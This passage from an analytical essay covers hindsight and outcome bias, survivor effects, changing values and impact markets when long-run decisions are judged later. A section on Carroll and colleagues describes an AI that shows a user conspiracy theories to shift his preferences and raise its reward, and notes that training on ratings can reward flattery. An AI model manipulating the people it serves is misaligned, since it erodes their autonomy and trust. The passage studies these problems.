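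American courts have disagreed about such clues. In *Sherrod v. Berry*, which *Hindsight Evidence* discusses, a police officer stopped a car carrying a robbery suspect. The driver reached into his coat, and the officer shot him dead. The officer said the driver had seemed to be reaching for a weapon, but the driver had none. In 1988 most of the appeal judges held that the jury should not hear that the driver was unarmed, because it would then know more than the officer had known. The dissenters thought this evidence would help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. *Hindsight Evidence* argues that courts should admit such evidence more often than they do. An unarmed man is less likely to have moved as if he were drawing a gun, so the missing weapon counts against the officer's account.

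The dissenters' argument is good when the judge can't see what the decision-maker saw and has reason to doubt the decision-maker's story. It is much weaker for long-run actions, even when the records are poor. Suppose the minutes of the ministers' meetings are lost, and a historian thinks the ministers were equally likely to have been careful or careless. Careful ministers would have picked a design with a 50% chance of working, and careless ones a design with a 10% chance. The risk of catastrophe is 9.5% under careful ministers and 9.9% under careless ones. A catastrophe should therefore lower the historian's belief that the ministers were careful from 50% to 49%.

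Knowing the outcome doesn't help resolve some disputes about values. The essay compares a treatment that costs $1 million and has a 25% chance of saving a patient with one that costs $50,000 and has a 15% chance. Whether the patient lives can't show which treatment strikes the right balance between money and life.

### Hindsight bias

Real judges react to outcomes much more strongly than this arithmetic justifies. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, once the outcome is known, how predictable it was. Fischhoff reported the standard experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence that stated how the event ended, with a different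 outcome for each group, so three of these groups read something false. All the students then estimated how probable each of the four outcomes had been, given the passage.

Students who read no outcome gave a British victory over the Gurkhas a 34% chance on average, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four different events. In every one, people who read that an outcome had happened thought it more probable, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The outcome they read also affected which facts they thought had mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed that the British had won rated this fact 5.8, and those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

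Some of this could have been legitimate learning. Fischhoff grants that a judge who had seen four identical wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas, could reasonably raise the chance of a Gurkha victory after hearing that they had won a fifth. So he also tested whether people could undo the effect. In a second experiment, 80 students learned an outcome and tried to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't known. In a third, 94 students guessed the estimates of other students who did not know the outcome. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who hadn't.

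A judge in 2126 who knows what happened but tries to use only the evidence of 2026 faces the same task as the students in the second and third experiments. Fischhoff calculated that reading an outcome roughly doubled its apparent odds. If a catastrophe doubled the odds in the same way, the ministers' 10% risk would seem to have been about 18%. Suppose the ministers had also rejected a more expensive programme, which would have cost 7 units and had a 50% chance of removing a tenth of the risk. At a risk of 10%, its expected benefit was 5 units, so they were right to reject it. At 18%, the expected benefit would have been about 9 units, and rejecting the programme would look negligent.

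Fischhoff writes in *Hindsight bias* that Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history of Pearl Harbor strongly influenced him. She described how critics blamed the American naval commander for missing signals of the attack that had been buried in noise. Fischhoff argues that this kind of judgement is unfair to the commander and also stops the critics from learning. People who feel they could have seen an event coming find no reason to revise the beliefs that failed to predict it.

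Later attempts to repeat his work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a substantial effect of 0.6 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), one of the failures, concludes that the original experiment replicates poorly. *Hindsight Evidence* cites two much broader reviews, of 122 and 95 studies, which found that the bias occurs under some conditions and that particular factors strengthen or weaken it. The bias is well enough established for organisers to guard against it, but they have no good reason to assume that every judge will be wrong by ten points.

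Part of hindsight bias may be a side effect of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study in which people misremembered their own earlier estimates even when they had since learned the correct values only for other, similar objects. Their estimates of new objects also improved. If that finding holds up, experts may find it hard to reconstruct what people believed in 2026 because the experts have learned something since.

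### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is rating a decision by how it turned out, which a judge can do even when they know exactly how probable the outcome was. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated the thinking behind 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Each student rated both versions, at different points in the list.

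Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias. The study had asked about the quality of the doctor's thinking, which was the same in both versions. People who believe that results affect what someone deserves, a position in the debate over moral luck, might defend blaming a doctor more when the patient dies, but that would not justify rating the same thinking as worse.

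The doctor in the medical cases might have known more than the students did, so in a third experiment the researchers used bets settled by a fair roulette wheel. A man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to +30, students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The result of the gamble affected their ratings even when he turned it down. They rated his decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 if it would have won. So even a judge who knew what would have happened without the programme might misuse that knowledge when rating the ministers.

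In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people recruited online, and published their plan beforehand. Each person saw only one version of a case, so nobody could remember and repeat an earlier rating. The effect appeared again, and this is much stronger evidence than the results from the original 20 students.

### A flood judged before and after

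Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, studied a decision much like the government's. A city has built a drawbridge and must decide whether to hire an operator in winter, when no boats use the river. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and could raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to cause a flood, which would do $1 million of damage. Hiring the operator is worthwhile if the yearly chance of a preventable flood is above 10%. American courts use the same comparison, known as the Hand formula, to decide whether someone who failed to take a precaution was negligent.

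The researchers randomly assigned 76 Stanford undergraduates to different versions of a half-hour recording with slides. One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before any flood. The others heard it at a trial, after the city had decided not to hire an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to consider only the information available when the city decided. At the hearing, six of 25 students (24%) wanted to hire the operator. At the trial, 29 of 51 (57%) found the city liable for not hiring one.

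Nobody knows the correct probability in this case. Witnesses testified that the river had reached dangerous levels 14 times in 60 years but had never risen as high as the new bridge. Kamin and Rachlinski accept that the students at the hearing may have been the ones who were wrong, since people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised. The students also decided without discussing the case as a jury would, and had no instructions on the burden of proof.

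A flood in the first winter is also evidence about how likely the river is to flood. The two most common estimates in the experiment were 5% and 15%. A juror who began by thinking these equally likely should, after one flood, consider 15% three times as likely as 5%, which raises the average estimate from 10% to 12.5%. So a rational juror could conclude that the city needs an operator next winter. But it would be a mistake to hold the city liable on those grounds, because it had to decide before the flood. The best reading of the results is that people don't separate what the city should do now from what it should have done before the flood, even when a judge has told them to.

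### Outcomes that reach an AI judge

An AI judge may have learned the outcome in training, which can substantially raise its score on a backtest. Suppose a model can forecast 60% of events correctly, but it learned the answers to 30% of the backtest questions in training. It will score 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%, and its developers may conclude that it forecasts much better than it does.

The choice of questions can also leak information about outcomes. Someone writing test questions in 2026 about events in 2020 will probably include one on a new coronavirus, which few people would have thought to ask about in 2019. A model could do well on such a test by guessing that the events it is asked about happened.

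Open questions, like the Kickstarter projects that Csaszar and colleagues used, avoid both kinds of leakage. Other researchers have used events after the end of a model's training, or invented data. Nobody can wait a century for a test of this kind, and the models trained only on old text described in the previous section are still weak, so invented cases are the most practical option for testing how an AI judge responds to outcomes. Organisers could repeat Fischhoff's design by writing a file on an imaginary government's decision, then giving one copy of the AI the file alone and other copies the file with different endings added. The AI can't remember what happened to a government that never existed, so any difference between the ratings would come from the endings.

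Such a test would not find every fault. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney's complaint that historians make the existing order look inevitable by giving prominence to the forces that won. An AI that learned about the past from history books has read many such accounts, and Csaszar and colleagues note that models can reproduce the distortions of prevailing narratives.

### Keeping the outcome out of the verdict

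The simplest remedy is to tell judges to consider only what people knew at the time. Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) gives this advice to staff who review one another's decisions. It is sensible, but much the same instruction hardly helped Fischhoff's students. According to Kamin and Rachlinski's review of earlier work, researchers have also tried, without success, to warn people about hindsight bias, urge them to try harder, make the task more personally relevant and pay them for unbiased answers.

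Asking judges to think of other ways events could have gone has worked better, but only in some forms. In the studies where it reduced the bias, people had to give reasons why another outcome might have occurred or list facts that supported it. None of the techniques removed the bias completely. Kamin and Rachlinski tried a milder version at one of their two trials, where the judge asked the jurors to "think of all the ways" the event might have happened differently. The instruction made no difference. Of the jurors who heard it, 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who did not.

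Imagining alternatives may backfire. Tetlock (2015) says in *Skillful Backward and Forward Reasoning in Time* that when ordinary people consider how easily they might never have met their partner, they become more convinced that fate brought them together, but superforecasters don't. A panel should therefore write out specific alternatives before scoring anything, and the organisers should prefer members who can take those alternatives seriously.

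Judging a decision from the file as it stood at the time partly helps. A reader with a good file has no excuse for inferring what the ministers knew from what happened later, but still knows the outcome. Writing down a forecast doesn't stop people from feeling that they knew all along, either. Rubin discusses a survey of 351 researchers who were presenting their results at conferences. Those who had registered their plans in advance found their results no more or less expected than the others did. A record is still useful because other people can check it, whatever the people who wrote it now believe they thought.

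Blinding deals with the cause of the problem by keeping the outcome from the judge. The legal scholars Wexler and Schopp proposed splitting trials so that jurors would learn the result only after deciding whether someone had acted negligently. Kamin and Rachlinski think this may be the only way to eliminate the bias, but they see great practical difficulties. Jurors would guess from the fact of a trial that something had gone wrong. Courts often separate liability from damages, and some studies suggest that juries then find less liability, but courts don't do this to hide the outcome.

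It would be even harder to find someone in 2126 who hadn't heard of a 1,000-unit catastrophe, and the catastrophe might leave no one to judge. The organisers could disguise the file by changing the names and dates and mixing it with invented files. An easier solution is to appoint an independent panel in 2027, when there is no outcome to hide. That panel couldn't use letters and diaries that come to light later and show what the ministers really knew, but the organisers could give those to a second panel after removing anything that reveals the outcome.

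Under the business judgment rule, by contrast, American courts presume that a company's directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Shareholders who can't rebut that presumption will nearly always lose their case, however badly the decision turned out. The court examines how the directors decided and mostly avoids asking whether they decided well, so it has less need to estimate in hindsight how likely a disaster was. But directors who follow the right procedure can escape criticism for a foolish decision. Such a rule would protect the ministers from unfair blame after a catastrophe, but it would not have caught a missing factor of 1/6,000 in their calculations.

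The case for hiding the outcome from judges is stronger for long-run actions than it was in *Sherrod v. Berry*, because doing so withholds so little legitimate information. A catastrophe should lower the judge's confidence in the design by 2.6 points, while in Fischhoff's experiments just reporting an outcome moved people's estimates by about 11. Planners who want to learn from the programme still need to know everything that happened, so the organisers could take the verdict in two stages. The panel would first score the decision without knowing the outcome. The organisers would record those scores and then reveal the outcome, and the panel would say what it wanted to change and why. If it lowered its estimate of the chance that the design works from 50% to 35%, it would have to cite evidence beyond the catastrophe itself, such as a filter that failed. It should change its rating of the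 ministers only if the new evidence showed what they knew in 2026.

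## When the action changes its own judge

A panel can reconsider a verdict in 2126 only if people are alive to sit on it. Those people may also hold values that the decision helped to spread. In either case, later judges can judge a reckless action favorably because the action affected who they are.

### Judges who survived

Suppose the ministers of 2026 also consider a gamble, such as letting laboratories experiment freely on dangerous pathogens. It would raise the risk of catastrophe during the century from 10% to 20%. A catastrophe would kill everyone and cost 1,000 units. If there is no catastrophe, the research will bring a benefit of 20 units. The expected value of the gamble is

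0.8 × 20 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −84

The ministers should refuse, but suppose they accept.

| What happens | Share of cases | Oracle's score | Score from a judge in 2126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 80% | +20 | +20 |
| A catastrophe that the gamble caused | 10% | −1,000 | No judge |
| A catastrophe that would have happened anyway | 10% | 0 | No judge |

The oracle scores every case, and its scores average −84. Every judge who survives to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise scores the gamble +20. These judges are right about what the gamble achieved in their own history, and more information about that history would not change their score. A better-informed judge's scores should average to the ministers' estimate, but that identity fails for the surviving judges because nobody is left to score the worst cases.

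Survivors could also undervalue the programme that reduces the risk. If they count only what they can see after a quiet century, they will score the programme at −1, 21 units below the gamble. On the evidence available in 2026, the programme was worth 88 units more than the gamble.

A judge can avoid this error by scoring the risk the ministers took instead of what happened afterward. Such a judge compares how likely a catastrophe was with and without the gamble, and gives −84 even after a quiet century.

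This judge still has to estimate the risk, and people's survival is part of the evidence. Suppose half the experts in 2026 had thought the gamble would raise the risk to 20%, and half that it would leave the risk at 10%. If the second group was right, the gamble was worth 0.9 × 20 = +18, so the ministers should have valued it at −33, the average of −84 and +18. A quiet century is slightly more likely if the gamble was harmless, so observing one lowers the probability that the gamble was dangerous from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9), or 47%, and raises the judge's score for the gamble from −33 to −30. A judge who moves from −33 to +20 has treated a lucky result as proof of safety.

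### What survivors can infer

Some researchers doubt that survivors should take even this small comfort. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that destroy observers occur, because no observer can find one in their own past. Tegmark and Bostrom had similarly argued in 2005 that if intelligent life takes at least 4.6 billion years to appear, observers will always find that their planet has been lucky, even if something sterilises a typical part of the universe every 1,000 years.

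Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disagrees, using a simplified model of supervolcanoes. Before each generation there is an unknown chance of an eruption, and life has a known chance of surviving each one. In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, the chance of an eruption is one half, and life survives one eruption in ten. Among generations that come through alive, the share that had an eruption is

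(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

Survivors would therefore tend to find one eruption in 11 generations, although the true rate is 5.5 times as high. Multiplying the rate they find by 5.5 to correct it would ignore how unlikely anyone would be to survive 11 generations at the higher rate.

Suppose the true rate must be either one eruption in two generations or one in 11, and the survivors find exactly one eruption in 11 generations. Life is about 280 times as likely to last that long at the lower rate. Given that it did last, a record of exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely at the higher rate. Together, these facts favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1 (280 divided by 3.9). Thomas argues that in general the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency over a long enough record is a good guide to the true one.

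The opposing view draws support from an analogy with fishing. Someone whose net has six-inch holes will catch no small fish, and so learns nothing about how many there are. Thomas replies that the catch is uninformative because the size of the holes is usually unrelated to what lives in the pond, whereas the survival of observers does depend on how often volcanoes erupt. He also imagines a Martian who is in no danger from the Earth's volcanoes but has studied the same geological record. The Martian would estimate the eruption rate in the ordinary way, and someone on Earth with the same evidence has no reason to reach a different answer.

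Philosophers disagree about what people may infer from their existence alone, and some would reject part of this argument. Thomas thinks we should be able to reason about chances in the ordinary way without waiting for them to agree. His case is persuasive, but it helps little in defending the gamble. Survival through one century is only weak evidence of safety, worth three units in the example. A judge in 2126 could learn much more by counting the accidents that nearly became catastrophes.

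### Being glad afterwards

Survivors may also approve of an action because it changed what they care about. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009), Elizabeth Harman describes deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realises that she will be glad the next day if she works, and concludes that she should work. This reasoning seems sensible for her, but it could lead a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby to the wrong choice. The girl should wait, even though she can foresee that she would love the child and be glad to have had him.

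The girl's later attitude is hard to fault. As a mother, she might accept, without being confused or misinformed, that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the world that contains her child. Harman instead faults a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, if people can foresee that they will reasonably prefer something later, when they will be no worse informed and no worse at judging, they should prefer it now.

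A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible. The standard for beliefs is always truth, which doesn't change, so people can treat a well-informed future self as an expert. But reasonable preferences depend partly on whom a person loves, and the girl does not yet have a child to love.

Harman agrees with the objection that the girl will be glad whatever she does, since if she waits she will love a later child just as much. But Harman thinks this does not fully explain the mistake, because it might suggest that both choices are reasonable. Harman also denies that people should choose the option that will make them more glad. In Harman's example, Mary has four children and barely makes ends meet, and a fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary had the child, she would find it unbearable to think of the child not existing, but if she did not, she would feel only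 the milder satisfaction of having been prudent.

Harman still defends her reasoning about the paper, because being glad of a choice is usually a sign of having chosen well. Gladness is a poor sign when it is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from attachment to someone the choice brought into existence or shaped. It is also a poor sign when people can't identify with who they would otherwise have become.

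Attachments of this kind are almost certain after a long-run action. Even trivial acts change who is later born, so nearly everyone alive in 2126 will owe their existence to what the government did in 2026, whichever option it chose. An action can therefore make the future much worse without making it worse for any particular person, a puzzle Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem.

Suppose one policy leads to a population in 2126 whose lives are worth 60 units each, while the alternative would have led to the same number of different people with lives worth 80. The people who exist are glad of the policy, and none of them would have been better off without it. The people who would have had better lives never exist, so they cannot object. A poll in 2126 might find almost universal approval whichever policy was chosen, so a judge could not use it to decide between them.

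The organisers could instead ask people whether the alternative would have been better. The young mother can honestly say yes, even though she doesn't wish it had happened. Most Chinese people born since 1980 would probably not exist without the one-child policy, but they can be glad to be alive and still condemn the policy.

### Choosing for people who will change

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a series of selves whose values may differ. He recommends choosing the option with the highest weighted average of the values these selves place on the life they get. In his example, Aneri is choosing between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She now values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. If she joins the police, her values will change to suit the work, and she will value the police job at 10 and the conservation job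 at 1. If she goes into conservation, her values will stay as they are.

Suppose Aneri ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of *w* and her future self a weight of 1 − *w*. The police job then scores 3*w* + 10(1 − *w*), and the conservation job scores 5. She should join the police if *w* is less than 5/7. With equal weights, the police job scores 6.5, which is higher than the conservation job's 5.

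Whichever job Aneri takes, she will be glad she did not take the other. Pettigrew considers this irrelevant, because the comparison uses the values of only one future self. For her future, he compares how much she would value each job while doing it, which is 10 as a police officer and 5 as a conservation officer. He illustrates the difference with two menus. On the first, the diner takes a pill that makes them love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and is then served the sorbet. On the second, the pill makes the diner hate both, though chocolate slightly less, and they are served the chocolate. The lemon menu is plainly better, although anyone who chooses it will wish the dessert had been chocolate.

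Pettigrew concludes that people should never reason from the fact that they will be glad. This seems too strong a reply to Harman, who says only that gladness is often a sign of a good choice. But Pettigrew's comparison gives the right answer about the two populations, because it compares the 80 units that one group would enjoy with the 60 that the other enjoys, rather than relying on which world either group prefers.

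It also favours actions that make people easier to please. Aneri's police training wins partly because it changes her standards. Pettigrew's weights offer some protection, since they can depend on how closely two selves are connected and how much their values overlap, so a future self with very different values may count for less. The weights also require a common scale to measure how strongly different selves value things. Pettigrew developed the theory for choices within one life, and a government would need separate reasons for giving the people of 2126 less weight because they disagree with the people of 2026.

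### Whose preferences count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem for AI systems that can influence the people they serve. It starts with a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent making a series of choices. The model consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, and a reward function that scores every step. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

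Carroll and colleagues add a set of cognitive states, which cover a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, *R*<sub>θ</sub>, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the world. The same step can then score differently under different θ, so someone has to decide which θ to use. The choice makes no difference if one policy is best under every θ the person could reach. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

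In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob now scores each showing at −100, but one showing will make him a believer who scores every further showing at +100. If the AI goes by how Bob feels at each step, it should convert him whenever there are at least three steps, because the later scores outweigh the first.

They suggest that the model could also describe a society whose collective values change. Suppose a government considers letting one company's AI run most public services for ten decades. By the values of 2026, each decade of this is worth −10 and each decade without it is worth 0. People who grow up with the arrangement value each decade of it at +10, and they are the majority from the fourth decade on. Without the arrangement, values would stay as they are. The table applies the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare to this case.

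| Objective | Whose values count | Verdict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those people hold in each decade | −30 + 70 = +40 | Rewards changing people's values |
| Final | Those people hold at the end | +100 | Ignores everyone who objected earlier |
| Initial | Those of 2026 | −100 | Can lock in values that people would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Those people would have held without the arrangement | −100 | Gives up on improving values beyond that |
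| Constrained real-time | Those of each decade, but no policy may alter how values develop | Rejected | May leave almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | Those of the present, looking one decade ahead | −10 | Misses later benefits and harms |
| Privileged | One set that someone has picked as correct | −100 or +100 | Someone has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | All that people could come to hold; each must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Rejected | One dissenting set can block a policy |

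The real-time verdict would be negative if the arrangement lasted less than six decades and positive if it lasted longer. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases: over a long enough period, the real-time objective will favour changing people's values if their average score after the change exceeds the best average available without it. Long-run actions are therefore especially exposed to this fault. Short horizons also have dangers. A recommendation system that looks only one step ahead will offer clickbait, because it ignores the trust it will lose later.

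Keeping to people's original values can also go wrong. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example of Parfit's about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. If he becomes one, he will come to hate it. An AI that follows his original values would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

We cannot tell from the numbers alone which objective is right. The figures in the table could also describe a country where most people object to educating girls but the government opens schools to them anyway. Children who attend the schools grow up to value them. Most readers will now prefer the final verdict of +100 to the initial verdict of −100, though the mathematics is the same. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whose story can be retold so that the influence on him seems desirable.

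ParetoUD is designed to avoid deciding which changes in values are legitimate. It allows a policy only if every reachable set of values rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. It then excludes any policy if another permitted policy is better by some of those sets of values and no worse by the rest. This is attractive, but it could block even the programme against a catastrophe. The programme breaks even if the loss from the catastrophe is 200 units, since 0.5 × 0.01 × 200 − 1 = 0. If people might come to hold values that put the loss any lower, the government could not fund it. The rule also requires a clear definition of doing nothing, which a government already running public services may not have.

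The paper's small, invented examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. Still, Carroll and colleagues assume in these examples that everyone's reward functions are already known, so better information about what people want would not remove the difficulty. Someone has to decide which influences are acceptable, or accept a rule so cautious that following it often means doing nothing.

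### When the winners build the judge

An AI judge built in 2036 may apply something close to the final objective without anyone choosing that objective. Carroll and colleagues argue that a common way of training language models already resembles it, because people rate an answer after reading it, when the model may already have flattered or persuaded them. The organisers of a later judgement could repeat the mistake on a larger scale if they adopt whichever AI people trust most at the time.

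Suppose two companies pursue rival strategies in 2026, and whichever company prevails trains the judge on its own values. The judge then approves of that company's strategy. The losing company's judge never exists, just as nobody is left to score the gamble after a catastrophe.

When an action may have changed its judge's values, the judge's approval deserves less weight than its disapproval. Suppose a strategy is equally likely to be good or bad, and an independent judge would be right about it 80% of the time. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that the winners' values lead the judge to approve either way. The judge will then approve of a good strategy 90% of the time and a bad one 60% of the time, so its approval raises the probability that the strategy is good only from 50% to 60%. An independent judge's approval would raise it to 80%. Disapproval lowers the probability to 20% in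 both cases, because a judge influenced by the winners' values in this way would never disapprove.

The organisers can reduce the problem by asking the AI for its findings of fact before its verdict, and checking those findings against the evidence the ministers stored in 2026. They can then use the findings to score the strategy by the values recorded in 2026, the values that prevail in 2036 and the values of the side that lost. If all three scores favour the strategy, the winners' influence on the judge's values hardly matters. If only the winners' values favour it, the organisers should find out why values changed. People who turned against a policy after learning how officials had coerced women have a better claim to be heard than people who came to support one after its opponents lost the means to publish.

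A model trained only on text from before the decision would also have values that the decision could not have influenced. But it would share the moral blind spots of 2026, so the organisers should use it as one judge among several. For a gamble that might kill everyone, the independent panel of 2027 has the further advantage that people will almost certainly still be alive to serve on it.

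## Paying people and training AI on the verdict

People behave differently once money depends on the verdict, even if the judge is independent. Someone who expects a reward in 2036 will favour actions that the judge is likely to score highly, and an AI trained on the judge's scores will do the same. If the scoring rule overlooks a harm, it can give an investor a reason to cause that harm, whereas a historian using the same rule may only be misled.

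### Paying for what worked

Charities usually ask for money before they start work, but under retroactive funding, a funder pays for projects that have already proved valuable. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* gives the example of a plan to end malaria in Senegal that would cost $1 million and be worth $5 million to the Senegalese. Foundations don't believe it will work, but investors pay the $1 million in exchange for impact certificates, which are tradable shares in the credit for whatever the project achieves. If the plan works, a foundation buys the certificates for $5 million.

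The investors have to predict which projects will succeed, while the foundation only has to recognise success. Suppose one such project in four succeeds. A foundation that can't predict which ones will succeed must spend $4 million for each success, while an investor whose picks succeed half the time spends $2 million. Both gain if the foundation buys a successful project's certificates at any price between those figures. Hypercerts' *Retrospective Impact Funding*, part of a plan for a system of digital certificates, adds that evaluations should become more honest. A foundation that is still deciding whether to pay for a project wants an accurate report on it, but once it has paid, it shares the project team's interest in a favourable one.

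Investors in long-run actions may have to wait a long time for their return. Suppose they pay the 1 unit that the government's programme costs, and a funder in 2126 will pay for the harm it prevented. If the century passes without a catastrophe, that funder can't tell whether the programme prevented one, so it pays the average benefit, about 5.5 units. It pays nothing after a catastrophe. The investors can expect 0.905 × 5.52 = 5 units, but five times their money after 100 years is a return of only 1.6% a year. Selling the certificates to other investors earlier doesn't help, because each buyer also wants a return for the years of waiting.

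The funder could pay in 2033 instead, once laboratories have installed the equipment and leaks have fallen. The programme has a 60% chance of reaching that point, and its expected benefit would then be 8.33 units, so the investors can again expect 5 units. Over seven years that is a return of about 26% a year. But the funder would be paying for fewer leaks and relying on a forecast that fewer leaks will make a catastrophe less likely.

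### A payment that cannot fall below zero

Investors profit if a project turns out well, but if it does harm they lose only what they put in. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, argue that people can therefore make money from a project that everyone expects to be harmful. Suppose a project has even odds of doing 100 units of good or 200 units of harm. Its expected value is

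0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50

A funder who pays the full value of successes will pay 100 units half the time and nothing the other half, so the expected payment is 50. Investors can therefore expect to gain by backing the project if it costs them less than 50. If the project fails, their certificates are worth nothing, just as if it had achieved nothing.

Astral Codex Ten describes a similar case in which the malaria plan also has a 25% chance of giving people cancer, which would do $100 million worth of harm. It estimates the plan's value at about −$20 million, yet investors who put in $1 million can expect to get back $3.75 million. Ordinary businesses also sometimes profit from risks that fall on other people, but the blog argues that charities should hold themselves to a higher standard because they exist to do good.

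A harmful charity can already start work if one donor believes in it, however many others refuse. Similarly, a certificate's price depends on the most that any future funder will pay. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt think that a market makes the problem much worse, because it adds uncertainty about how a project will turn out, on top of the differences between funders' views. Suppose 20 funders might buy the certificates of the −50 project if it succeeds, and each independently has a 5% chance of overlooking how reckless it was. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%, so the expected payment is still 0.5 × 0.64 × 100 = 32 units.

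### Paying no more than the project deserved in foresight

Impact Markets, a three-person team that built a small market of this kind, proposes a rule called attributed impact. In simplified form, a funder pays for the project's value in hindsight or its value in foresight, whichever is smaller. The −50 project then earns nothing even if it does 100 units of good, so investors have no reason to back it.

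This protection has a drawback. The table gives the expected payment under several rules for the −50 project, for a milder gamble, and for a long shot that never does harm. The long shot is the government's programme before subtracting its cost, and an oracle identifies the one case in 200 in which it prevents a catastrophe.

| Payment rule | Even odds of +100 and −200 | Even odds of +100 and −80 | 0.5% chance of +1,000 |
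|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight value, never below zero | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Smaller of the hindsight and foresight values, never below zero | 0 | 5 | 0.025 |
| Hindsight value, but only if the foresight value was positive | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| Hindsight value, with a fine equal to any harm | −50 | 10 | 5 |
| *Expected value of the project* | −50 | 10 | 5 |

Paying the smaller value removes almost all the reward for the long shot. The funder pays at most 5 units, and only once in 200 cases, so nobody would spend 1 unit on the programme. The cap reduces the reward much less if the funder knows less. A funder who can't tell which quiet centuries the programme saved would pay 5 units after every quiet century, or about 4.5 on average.

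If the foresight value were used only to decide who qualifies, the long shot would be rewarded again, but investors would be willing to spend up to 50 units on the milder gamble, which is worth 10. Of these rules, only the one with fines gives people the right incentive in all three cases.

Even a well-designed cap works only if funders apply it. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt expect many funders to prefer a simpler rule, such as buying whatever impact they like. Simple rules spread more easily, and a team that wants its market to grow has a reason to promote them. If nobody can stop new funders from joining, carefully training the first few may achieve little, especially if investors can profit by recruiting careless funders.

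Hindsight bias could also defeat the cap, because a funder usually estimates the foresight value after seeing that the project succeeded. In Fischhoff's experiments, learning an outcome roughly doubled its apparent odds. If learning of a success had the same effect here, even odds of success would look like a two-thirds chance, and the project's foresight value would seem to be zero instead of −50. If the possible harm were 190 units, the foresight value would seem to be +3 instead of −45. Investors who foresee this mistake can profit from it before anyone knows how the project will turn out.

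An independent panel could avoid the bias by recording a foresight value before the project starts. But retroactive funding was supposed to spare funders from evaluating every project in advance. Astral Codex Ten accepts that some of this benefit would be lost, but suggests that spotting a possible disaster is somewhat easier than predicting success. That is probably true of most charities, but it may not be true of research on dangerous pathogens, where an effect nobody has thought of could cause the disaster.

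People might also change a project after the panel has approved it. Suppose a safe project with a foresight value of +10 is about to fail. Its owners could add the −50 gamble, hoping that a success would earn them the original 10 units, and they would be no worse off if the gamble failed. Impact Markets replies that each certificate covers one specified project, so a funder should not pay for a different one. This answer is convincing for a delivery of mosquito nets but less so for a research group, which may not know at the start of the year what it will be studying by the end.

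More generally, the team replies that the danger is not new. People have long offered prizes for results without asking whether the attempt was wise, and these prizes don't routinely cause catastrophes. Anyone with money and a social media following can already reward whatever they like. The team also doubts that investors will put much money into a project the main funders disapprove of just because a careless funder might appear later.

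That last point should limit the danger while markets are small. The record of prizes is weaker evidence, because the worry is about rare disasters. If one contest in 1,000 led to a catastrophe, there would still be a 90% chance of seeing none in 100 contests.

### Making investors pay for harm

Since fines would give the right incentive, several people who commented on Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's essay tried to find a way of collecting them. One suggested that everyone who wants retroactive funding should first deposit some money, which the funder can destroy if the project does harm. With a deposit of *K* units, investors in the −50 project can expect

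0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × *K*

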